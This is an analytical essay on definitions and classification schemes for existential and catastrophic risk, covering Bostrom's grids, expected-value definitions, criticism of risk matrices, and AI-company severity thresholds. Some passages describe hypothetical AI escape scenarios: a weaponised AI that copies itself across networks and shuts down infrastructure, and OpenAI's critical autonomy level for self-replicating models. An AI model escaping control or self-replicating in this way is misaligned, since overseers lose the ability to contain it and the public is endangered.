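Separate categories are also useful in practice because they show which danger a measure reduces. Daniel points out that disaster shelters make humanity's survival more likely but don't improve the survivors' future. Conversely, guaranteeing that every superintelligent AI would shut down after a thousand years would do little to prevent extinction but would rule out long-lasting suffering caused by AI. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other, so that people who rank the two differently can support the same work.

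It seems best to treat existential and suffering catastrophes as overlapping categories. A permanent global hellscape is both, painless extinction is only an existential catastrophe, and the universe that is three quarters happy is arguably only a suffering catastrophe. The extra column works for the hellscape, which nearly everyone would consider worse than extinction. It works less well for most other s-risks, because the people who suffer share the world with people who don't, and the diagram provides no way to weigh one group against the other.

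### Potential and expected value

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to a "permanent and drastic" loss of potential, and critics have questioned both adjectives. Torres objects that the definition would exclude an event that crippled a civilisation for billions of years if the civilisation then recovered, because the damage would not be permanent.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for the same reasons as any other. But if humanity does escape, its potential was not permanently lost. They conclude that potential "isn't binary" and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the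 average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

Five years later, Toby Ord returned to the idea of potential in *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). In a note, Ord considers one natural reading of this definition, that humanity's potential is the value of the best future it can still reach.

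On that reading, the two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under a world tyranny is worth nothing. Humanity has an 80% chance of the flourishing future. Then a regime takes over, and the chance that anyone will ever overthrow it is 1%, the figure that Greaves uses in an example called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch":

| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
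|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | 80 | 1 |

Humanity has lost 79 of 80, or about 99%, of its expected value, even though the best future still possible is as good as before. Expected value is surely the right measure of the loss, because a 1% chance of escape is not much comfort.

Oddly, the definition in terms of expected value gives the same name to losses of very different sizes. The takeover lowered expected value by 79. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value falls only from 1 to 0, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it removes most of what was left. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and suggest that the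 origin of life may have been one.

Greaves argues that the disagreement disappears on the best understanding of "potential". Another reason she rejects the reading based on the best possible future is that, strictly speaking, nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so potential in this sense would never fall. Ord's note also considers a reading on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves thinks this excludes too much. It assumes that humanity will act for the best, but people worry about a permanent tyranny because they don't expect that. She concludes that the remaining reading makes potential the same as expected value.

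Changing the measure doesn't settle whose future counts. Torres imagines that the first uploaded mind belongs to a religious extremist. It copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, kill everyone, and go on to flourish in space. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and may have reached its potential, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres would fix this by asking whether the survivors are a population that we care about. Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to include our descendants, which leaves open whether these machines are among them. A definition based on value has much the same problem, because someone still has to decide how much the machines' future is worth.

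### Before or after the event, and by whose estimate

Even if value is the right measure, a definition has to specify when to assess the loss and which probabilities to use. Greaves works through the options.

If we judge an event afterwards by what it led to, helping a stranger across the road could count as an existential catastrophe. The small delay could change which children people later conceive, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have been born could found a permanent world tyranny, causing the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves calls this implication "arguably a little strange" but not absurd, because nobody could have known, and it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

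We could avoid the result by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths are part of what we mean by the 2004 tsunami. But this rule would also exclude human extinction, because most of the loss from extinction lies in the centuries that would have followed. Judging by expected value is a simpler solution, since helping the stranger was beforehand no more likely to lead to a tyranny than to prevent one.

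Expected value can be calculated with different kinds of probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which hold whatever anyone believes. Greaves mostly uses evidential probabilities, which are those a person's evidence supports. The choice matters in her example of the secret lock-in, in which only a tyranny's inner circle knows that it is permanent. Suppose the public's evidence gives a 10% chance of permanence, and that a future without the tyranny is worth 100 and a future under permanent tyranny is worth 0. The expected value on that evidence is 90. If someone then leaks proof that the regime can never fall, the expected value drops to 0. The leak is therefore an existential catastrophe if any event that lowers expected value this far counts as one.

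Greaves would rather say that the leak revealed a catastrophe. She wants a calculation that treats the leak like a falling barometer, which is evidence of a storm but does not cause it. For this she uses a method from decision theory called counterfactual imaging. It uses the probability that the regime would be permanent if the proof were to appear, rather than the probability that it is permanent given that the proof has appeared. The proof would not make the regime stronger, so the probability stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 90, and only the takeover counts as a catastrophe.

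Using objective chances leads to the same verdict, because the real chance that the regime would last was already close to 1 when the proof came out. But these chances have to come from some theory. If physics is deterministic, the chance of what actually happens is always 1, so no event could ever lower the expected value of the future. A coin still has an even chance of landing heads in the ordinary sense, and political science might provide such chances for regimes, but then someone has to choose between sciences that describe the world at different levels. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication. However, once everybody has known about a takeover for years, their evidence already includes it, so the takeover no longer lowers expected value. She suggests judging it by the evidence people had before it happened.

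Her preferred definition measures the loss against immediate, painless extinction. Write *E* for the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*(C) for what it would be if the event C occurred, and *E*(X) for what it would be if humanity painlessly died out. C is an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent and:

*E* − *E*(C) > α × (*E* − *E*(X))

The fraction α specifies what counts as "large" and might be 0.9. In the narrow escape hatch example, *E* is 80, *E*(C) is 1 and *E*(X) is 0. The loss is 80 − 1 = 79, which exceeds 0.9 × 80 = 72, so the takeover qualifies.

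Greaves says explicitly that this works only if extinction would be very bad. It fails, for example, for someone who thinks that humanity's future will contain more suffering than happiness. They might put *E* at −10, which makes the right-hand side −9. An event that changed nothing would cause a loss of 0, which is greater than −9, so it would count as an existential catastrophe if one treats a loss of zero as permanent. People with this view could still use the concept, but they would need a different benchmark.

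### Futures that vary by degree

Greaves regards the vagueness of α as harmless. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has a more basic objection, that any such line leaves out too much. He published a series of papers called *Better Futures* in August 2025 and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, written with Guive Assadi, in January 2026.

Their main example is a choice about world government. Terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a future without this government is worth 100, the options compare as follows:

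| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| Strong world government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

MacAskill and Assadi divide the difference in value between the options into two parts. The gain from a higher chance of survival is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the loss from a worse future is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. Under maxipok, only the gain counts, because a 5% loss is far from drastic, so the principle favours the worse option. The world government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

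The rule would be safe if every future were either excellent or nearly worthless. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that this is true. Forethought's paper calls this assumption Dichotomy and examines three reasons for believing it.

The first is convergence. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would keep improving until it reached 90%. But if an immortal dictator ruled the world, the future would depend on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

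Another possibility is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. A hundred billion free and happy people in a restored natural world may sound about as good as a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi reply that misery has no matching limit, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system were nearly as good as possible, even a chance of about one in 10²² that all the others became hells would outweigh its value, and survival would be a bad bet. Anyone who accepted that conclusion would have little reason to adopt a rule that treats survival as the main goal.

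The third reason is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other, so any future that missed it would be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they point out that even if it is true, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If only half of them put their resources to the best use, the future would still achieve about half of its possible value.

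Someone could also defend maxipok by claiming that only an existential catastrophe makes a lasting difference. MacAskill and Assadi, however, think the indefinite lock-in of some values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. For instance, advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution and keep exact copies of themselves to guard against change. This prediction is conjecture, as is the assumption that lesser changes will fade. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on "grand challenges", defined as events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This is also a threshold, but it selects problems worth working on and does not declare any outcome acceptable.

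The best reply is a comment on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the paper. The commenter thinks that MacAskill and Assadi attack an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy, and that a weaker one would be enough to guide most decisions. The weaker version would be that most bad lock-ins would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and a person following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The commenter adds that showing the rule to be wrong in some cases does not provide a better one, and that the paper does not establish that people who pursued its alternatives would do more good.

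The weaker claim fits Greaves's formula well, since a future with less than 10% of its value has lost more than 90%. Nobody knows how often the claim holds. The world government is a clear exception, with a loss of 5%, and the commenter accepts that the half-and-half division of space is another. That division would be an existential catastrophe if α were 0.4 but not if α were 0.9, so its classification depends on a number that nobody claims to know. Expected values are more informative than the category for comparing options like these.

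Another comment on *Against Maxipok* defends the line on the political grounds that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to lock in. This is a strong argument for cooperating to prevent extinction. It is weaker for the rest of the top category, because a one-party state has no obvious reason to sign a treaty that treats permanent one-party rule as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it will do.

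## Objections from risk analysis and AI ethics

Torres, Greaves and MacAskill each looked for a better way to rank outcomes, but other critics doubt that risks should be sorted into ranked categories at all. One of their objections is mathematical. It appeared in the same year as Bostrom and Cirkovic's grid, but it was aimed at the risk matrix used by engineers.

### Ranking errors in risk matrices

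Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined tables like the American military's, which assign a priority to each combination of severity and probability. Such a table can put very unequal risks in the same category or rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's simplest case. Each axis has two levels, low and high. A hazard that is low on both axes counts as low risk, one that is high on both counts as high risk, and the rest are medium. The true size of a risk is its frequency multiplied by its severity. Now suppose that worse hazards happen less often, so that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity, and that the line between low and high is at 0.5 on both axes:

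| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Rating in the matrix | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating and the largest risk. Other examples would give the same result because, on this line, every low-rated hazard has a risk of at least 0.125 and every medium-rated hazard has a risk of at most 0.125. A manager who always dealt with the medium-rated hazard first would almost always choose wrongly and would do better tossing a coin. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. These cases may be common, since people work hardest to make the worst hazards rare.

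Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats another of Cox's examples, which uses an edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small one's severity is negligible and the large one's is marginal or critical, so the second machine gets higher priority. Yet the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

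The errors arise because the cells have horizontal and vertical edges, while hazards of equal risk lie along a curve that slopes downwards, since a rarer hazard has to be more severe to carry the same risk. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if a top-priority cell shares an edge with a bottom-priority one, an equal-risk curve crosses that edge, so some hazards in the bottom-priority cell are riskier than some in the top-priority cell. A table therefore needs at least one category in between to separate the largest risks from the smallest reliably.

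Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Vatanpour and her colleagues are less critical. They tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more serious infections were much rarer, which is the condition under which the warning applies. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand, but the larger risks were in the higher category. The researchers found a ranking error only after adding four hypothetical hazards that fitted the same pattern. They would use the matrix to inform decisions, but not as the main basis for them.

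Another reply is to stop treating the matrix as an approximation of frequency times severity. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), a paper on issuing and evaluating warnings, uses the matrix to define the right level of warning. The conflict that Cox found then arises only if someone also measures risk by the product of frequency and severity. This makes the method consistent but doesn't show that the matrix's priorities are good, and the paper requires the matrix to be an adequate model of the risk.

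### What carries over to a grid without probability

Bostrom's grids have no frequency axis, so some of Cox's results do not apply to them directly. These include the findings that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%, and that matrices can do worse than random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Widespread harms similarly tend to be less severe than narrow ones, but the grids leave such pairs unranked instead of ranking them wrongly.

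The ranking errors carry over if total harm is the number of people affected multiplied by the harm to each, which Bostrom's assumption that value adds up allows. The 2013 grid ranks genocide above a recession in one country because both are local and genocide is more severe. If the genocide kills all 1,000 members of a people, and each loses 40 years of life, the total loss is 40,000 years. If each of 300 million people loses the equivalent of one day in the recession, the total is about 820,000 years, roughly twenty times the harm of the genocide.

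The 2013 grid can misrank risks because its local row covers both a people of 1,000 and a country of 300 million. By Cox's standard, one cell safely outranks another only if it is higher on both axes, which is true of 30 of the grid's 105 pairs of cells. This error matters only to people who accept ranking risks by adding up harm across people.

The 2008 grid has a related problem, because it divides risks into global catastrophic ones and all others, with no category in between. Some risks outside the global catastrophic category must therefore be worse, on the same measure of harm, than some inside it. For example, the category excludes a genocide that kills millions in one region but includes a mild harm to most of humanity. Bostrom and Cirkovic decline to say exactly where between 10,000 and 10 million deaths a global catastrophe begins, and this imprecise range works roughly like the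 missing middle category.

The top corner of the 2013 grid is less prone to ranking errors than the other cells, since its row already requires harm to all or almost all future generations. But Cox's objection that nobody can objectively assign uncertain consequences to a severity category applies to it in full. Two people who agree about the physics of a devastating nuclear war may still disagree about whether the survivors would ever recover, so one would put the war in the top corner and the other in the global row.

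Cox also argued that the categories in a matrix can't determine how to divide a budget among safety measures. This objection applies even more strongly to Bostrom's grid, which omits both probability and cost, though he never offered it for that purpose.

Ordinal categories are still useful where nobody can supply the numbers. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harms from AI, defends them because there may be no meaningful way to measure the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms, but people can often agree on which is worse. The argument also fits Bostrom's severity axis, since "endurable" and "crushing" are easier to rank than to measure.

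### Classifying by how disaster happens

A correct ranking of outcomes might still be of little help to someone trying to prevent them. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas object that Bostrom's diagram gives little guidance on how to distinguish the many risks in the cell marked X. An asteroid impact and a permanent tyranny share that cell, but preventing them requires different measures.

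"Governing Boring Apocalypses" borrows a formula from the study of natural disasters, in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard. Weak buildings make a city vulnerable to it, and being in an earthquake zone exposes the city. In the paper's words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The formula is meant to show that people can reduce a risk by working on any of the three factors. It is not meant for calculation, since the factors have no units.

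Liu and his colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four kinds by how they arise. The first kind is part of being human, and includes the need for food and air as well as ageing, which caused so many problems for Bostrom's grids. The second comes from failing to act, such as having no defence against asteroids. The third comes from acting carelessly, such as feeding the world from a few staple crops that one disease could destroy. People maintain the fourth kind on purpose, as in nuclear deterrence, which requires weapons that could go off. Liu and his colleagues expect laws and policies to be most useful for the last three kinds, which correspond to omission, negligence and intention in law.

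"Governing Boring Apocalypses" argues that research on existential risk concentrates on spectacular hazards and overlooks slow collapses in which no single event would look existential. If a civilisation is fragile enough, a minor shock may start a chain of failures that ends it.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) also divides a disaster into three parts, but different ones: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. Critical systems range from physical and biological processes to social and technological ones, such as food supply and health care. Damage can spread through natural processes such as winds and ocean currents, human networks such as air travel, or things that copy themselves, such as viruses. Prevention may fail at the level of individuals, institutions,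 or relations between states.

One AI scenario shows how these schemes differ from the grid. A government builds an AI system as a weapon to find and exploit software flaws without human help. The system escapes, copies itself from network to network, and shuts down power stations, water supplies and hospitals on every continent.

To place this event, a user of the 2013 grid has to know how it ends. If engineers restore power within weeks, it is global and endurable. If most of humanity dies before the survivors rebuild, it is global and crushing. If they never rebuild, it is an existential catastrophe of the kind Bostrom calls unrecovered collapse. The other schemes can classify the event before anyone knows the ending:

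| Classification | How it describes the attack | Measures it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 grid | Global and endurable, global and crushing, or existential, depending on recovery | None in particular |
| Avin and colleagues | Power, water and health systems fail; self-copying software spreads through global networks; regulators fail to stop the project | Make critical digital systems resilient, restrict the spread of the technology, make regulators independent |
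| Liu and colleagues | The hazard is the AI weapon; hospitals and power stations are vulnerable because they share the same flawed equipment, and exposed because they share a network | Vary the equipment, repair known flaws, disconnect what need not be online |

The entry on regulators follows a lesson that Avin and his colleagues draw from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. An agency in charge of both the safety and the success of an AI weapons programme would have the same conflict of interest. Liu and his colleagues add that intelligence agencies sometimes know of flaws in widely used software and leave them unfixed to use in their own attacks, which would make the vulnerability intentional.

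Classifying by mechanism can also show where one measure would help against several dangers. Ways to produce food without sunlight, for example, would help after an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Bostrom and Cirkovic made a similar point about grain reserves, but their diagram does not show it.

These schemes have their own difficulties. Avin's team tabulates systems and spreading mechanisms for eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, but leaves out failures of prevention because including them would multiply the scenarios. That omission matters because a pandemic caused by a government's neglect of animal health needs a different remedy from one that escapes from a laboratory. Liu and his colleagues' categories can be hard to apply. They list AI as a form of exposure and misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability, although in the scenario above the AI weapon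 is most naturally the hazard.

The best defense of Bostrom is that classifying causes cannot replace classifying outcomes. Liu and his colleagues say they do not particularly dispute his account of the outcomes to avoid, but object to the narrow range of paths that researchers have studied. A causal scheme can show that a disease and a computer worm both spread by copying themselves, but people must still judge which would be the worse disaster. Avin and his colleagues acknowledge that a measure useful against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost matter too.

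*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two approaches. It describes each risk by its attributes and maps the steps that lead to harm, but still treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

### A colour scale with probability

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, wanted something as simple as the Torino scale that would cover every large danger. They redrew Bostrom's chart with human extinction at the centre, and assigned colours mainly by the chance of extinction over the next hundred years. The colours also correspond to levels of action that other researchers had proposed:

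| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Example | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects as large as the one that built the atomic bomb |
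| Red | 10–100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing and strict regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis about to become a world war | Extreme war footing |

This fixes a weakness of the grid, which puts an asteroid and an uncontrolled AI in the same cell. The wide bands also suit the evidence, since few people can defend an estimate of extinction risk to within a factor of ten.

Turchin and Denkenberger convert disasters that leave survivors into a probability of extinction. They give a catastrophe that kills a billion people at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction, and a collapse of civilisation a 10% chance. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at roughly 10%. Assuming such a war would bring down civilisation, the chance of extinction from it is 10% of 10%, or 1%, which is orange on their scale.

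The result depends heavily on the conversion, and three defensible guesses produce three different colours. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Luke Oman, who helped to model nuclear winter and thought that a severe one would have a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone. With his figures, the same war has an extinction risk of 0.001% at most, which is green or on the border of yellow. The 80,000 Hours estimate for nuclear war, about 0.01%, is yellow.

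The rating for AI is also hard to interpret. Red stands for a probability of at least 10%, but a second table in the paper lists AI that does not share human goals under disasters that would destroy all life on Earth, with a probability of 1–10%. Turchin and Denkenberger let experts raise a colour to reflect severity or urgency, or agree on a colour when nobody knows the probability. A member of the public therefore can't tell whether red means a high probability or a strong warning. Cox criticised risk matrices for this kind of ambiguity.

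The recommended actions have the opposite problem, since they depend only on the colour and not on the type of danger. Rationing might help in a famine, but it is not obvious how it would help control an AI system. Choosing a remedy requires the causal information that Avin, Liu and their colleagues tried to organise.

### Contested ideals in the definition

Turchin and Denkenberger measured extinction because they thought nobody could measure lost potential. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object on moral and political grounds to defining existential risk by lost potential. They say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, combining utilitarianism, transhumanism (which aims to improve human beings through technology) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). They argue that a definition built on these views cannot represent humanity because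 most people do not share them.

Cremer and Kemp's clearest example appears in Knowt's *Lecture 14 & 15, February 19th & 24th*, a set of student notes that quotes their paper. In one future, a nuclear war soon kills everyone. In the other, people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but make no major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both as existential catastrophes, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to treat them as morally equivalent. The 2013 grid puts the second future in the top corner, a row above a 300-year global tyranny and three rows above genocide.

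Bostrom partly answers this objection in his papers by stating his ethical assumptions openly and saying that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. Placing the two futures in the same cell also does not imply that they are equally bad, because a grid does not distinguish between outcomes within a cell. But he called permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction, and he recommended policies to governments on behalf of humankind. An assumption that most of the public would reject is harder to defend as a basis for public policy than as a premise in philosophy.

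Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. This shows that transhumanists were unrepresentative, but it is not evidence that their ideals are mistaken. A small group can be right about a danger that everybody else has overlooked.

The case for preventing extinction does not depend on these ideals. Almost any extinction in the near future would kill about eight billion people against their will, which is a terrible wrong on any view that gives people a right to life. People who don't care how many people live in the future may still care about their own children, or about languages, religions and sciences that need successors to continue. Bostrom himself mentions some reasons of this kind. Such reasons also count against a permanent tyranny, since its subjects would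 lose their freedom.

The same reasons give little support to the claim that a peaceful, fair and technologically static future is a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's main proposal therefore seems sensible. They would separate the study of how extinction and global catastrophes might happen from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Researchers could then work together on preventing a pandemic without first agreeing on what humanity should become. Values would still enter the research, because somebody has to decide which disasters are worth studying.

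### Present harms and injustice

Critics of AI make a different moral objection. They argue that emphasizing extinction draws attention away from people whom computer systems are already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, cites the editorial.

Krisper gives the example of a formula that Austria's employment service introduced in 2018. It scored jobseekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, gender, disability and education. The weights came from historical data, so the formula reproduced existing inequalities and gave women lower scores than men. On Bostrom's grid, the harm would be local and endurable, in the same cell as a recession in one country.

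The objection concerns both the low position and what Bostrom's axes leave out. They record how many people lose and how much they lose, but not who caused the loss, whether it was deserved, or whether it fell on people who were already badly off. Suppose two women each lose a place on a training course, one because of a random computer error and the other because the formula counts her gender against her. A scale of harm treats the two cases alike because the women lose the same amount, but the second woman has also suffered an injustice.

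The 2013 grid places genocide below ageing because it classes both as "crushing" in severity and ageing affects more people. This ranking is correct as to the number of deaths, but genocide, unlike ageing, is a crime, and many people would think it wrong to rank the two on one scale at all.

Defenders of the grid can say that it ranks risks only when their probabilities are equal. A discriminatory formula already in use is certain to do harm, while an AI catastrophe is uncertain, so the grid doesn't rank the formula below the catastrophe. Bostrom also said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The grid can be a useful measure of how much people would lose without being a complete guide to what matters.

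This defence works well for the diagram but less well for some of the arguments that accompany it. When Bostrom multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ future lives, the product exceeds almost any harm to people now alive, so uncertainty no longer keeps present victims from being outweighed. His 2002 remark that the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples" from humanity's perspective also invites the criticism, because those disasters included a war in which the Nazis murdered millions of Jews. An ethicist can accept the grid as a description of scale and still reject the claim that scale should dominate.

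Critics also object that existential risk from AI is speculative. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined the background assumptions of 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and described the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested. A contested danger may still deserve precautions, but how many depends on its probability, which the grid omits.

Liu and his colleagues connect the two concerns by suggesting that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda, none of them catastrophic alone, could destroy the trust and cooperation that people need to manage larger risks. Somebody worried about extinction would then have a reason to care about these harms. This is unlikely to fully satisfy the critics, because a woman turned away by a biased formula has a complaint whether or not her case affects humanity's survival.

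### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms is partly a prediction about how people react, which researchers can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various dangers.

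People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but the headlines did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained high. If attention to one danger crowded out the other, that concern should have fallen. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If so, campaigners who fear extinction may have practical reasons to talk about present harms too.

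*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes too far in taking the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems. Her experiments measured what people said soon after reading headlines, and a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. Months of news coverage might also have effects that a few headlines do not.

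Unlike worry, money and parliamentary time are limited. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on studying biased hiring software, and a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose what to put in it. Cremer and Kemp calculated that the foundation Open Philanthropy had made $196 million of grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, not all of them existential. That figure does not show that the grants drew money away from AI ethics, because the money might otherwise have gone to malaria nets or biosecurity. To find out, researchers would have to follow particular funders and legislatures over time and see what they cut back when they took up existential risk.

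## Severity thresholds in AI company policies and law, 2023 to 2026

In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Cirkovic set no exact lower limit for "global catastrophic risk". From 2023, AI companies set more definite thresholds to decide when to hold back dangerous models, and legislators did the same to decide which risks and accidents developers must report. They used the words "catastrophic", "severe" and, at first, "existential", but for much smaller disasters than Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind.

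### OpenAI's 2023 definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, is a plan for tracking dangerous abilities in the company's models. A footnote defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could kill or severely harm many people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition covers existential risk along with lesser disasters.

The 2008 grid also places existential risks in one corner of a wider catastrophic category. But the footnote cites no source, and anyone who considers extinction a catastrophe would nest the two terms this way. The phrase "existential risk" is better evidence of a connection, since it seems to have entered the field with Bostrom's 2002 paper. But it was in general use by 2023, so OpenAI's staff could have learned it without reading him.

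Existential risk does not have its own level in the framework. OpenAI graded models rather than disasters, from low to critical, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The levels describe what a model can do. For weapons they run as follows:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine |
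| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat |
| High | Help an expert develop a new threat, or help someone with basic training create one |
| Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or complete the whole process without human intervention |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or lower. The levels determined what the company could do with a model, much as the values in the American military's risk matrix determined who could accept a hazard.

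Harm appears only in the reasons given for each level. OpenAI justified the critical level for weapons partly by saying that a new pathogen could cause millions of deaths, which approaches the 2008 reference point of 10 million. It justified the critical level for autonomy by saying that a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would be very hard to control. Such a model might cause an existential catastrophe or a costly nuisance. The scale rates both abilities "critical" without ranking the disasters they might cause. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative.

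### "Severe harm" in 2025

Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this definition with one of "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

The new definition replaces "many individuals" with a rough number, thousands of people, and drops the mention of existential risk. Extinction still qualifies, but a permanent world tyranny might not. If it took power without bloodshed and kept the economy running, it could fall below both thresholds, although Bostrom's 2013 grid puts it in the top corner. The 2023 definition covered such a regime because it included existential risk.

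OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. In 2023 it had described the critical level of persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A definition based on deaths and dollars is poorly suited to a harm that mainly affects who holds power. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules on political uses and its investigations of misuse instead.

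To be tracked under the 2025 framework, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the capability behind the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the thresholds for deaths, injuries or money.
- **Net new:** people could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
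- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy existed.

The last criterion differs from Bostrom's similar-sounding distinction between endurable and crushing harms because a harm can meet it either by being felt at once or by being impossible to remedy. Suppose a cyberattack closes a country's banks for a week and costs $300 billion, after which engineers restore everything. Bostrom would call the attack endurable, but it meets OpenAI's criterion because people feel it at once. A slow harm that people could remedy fails the criterion, even if nobody ever remedies it.

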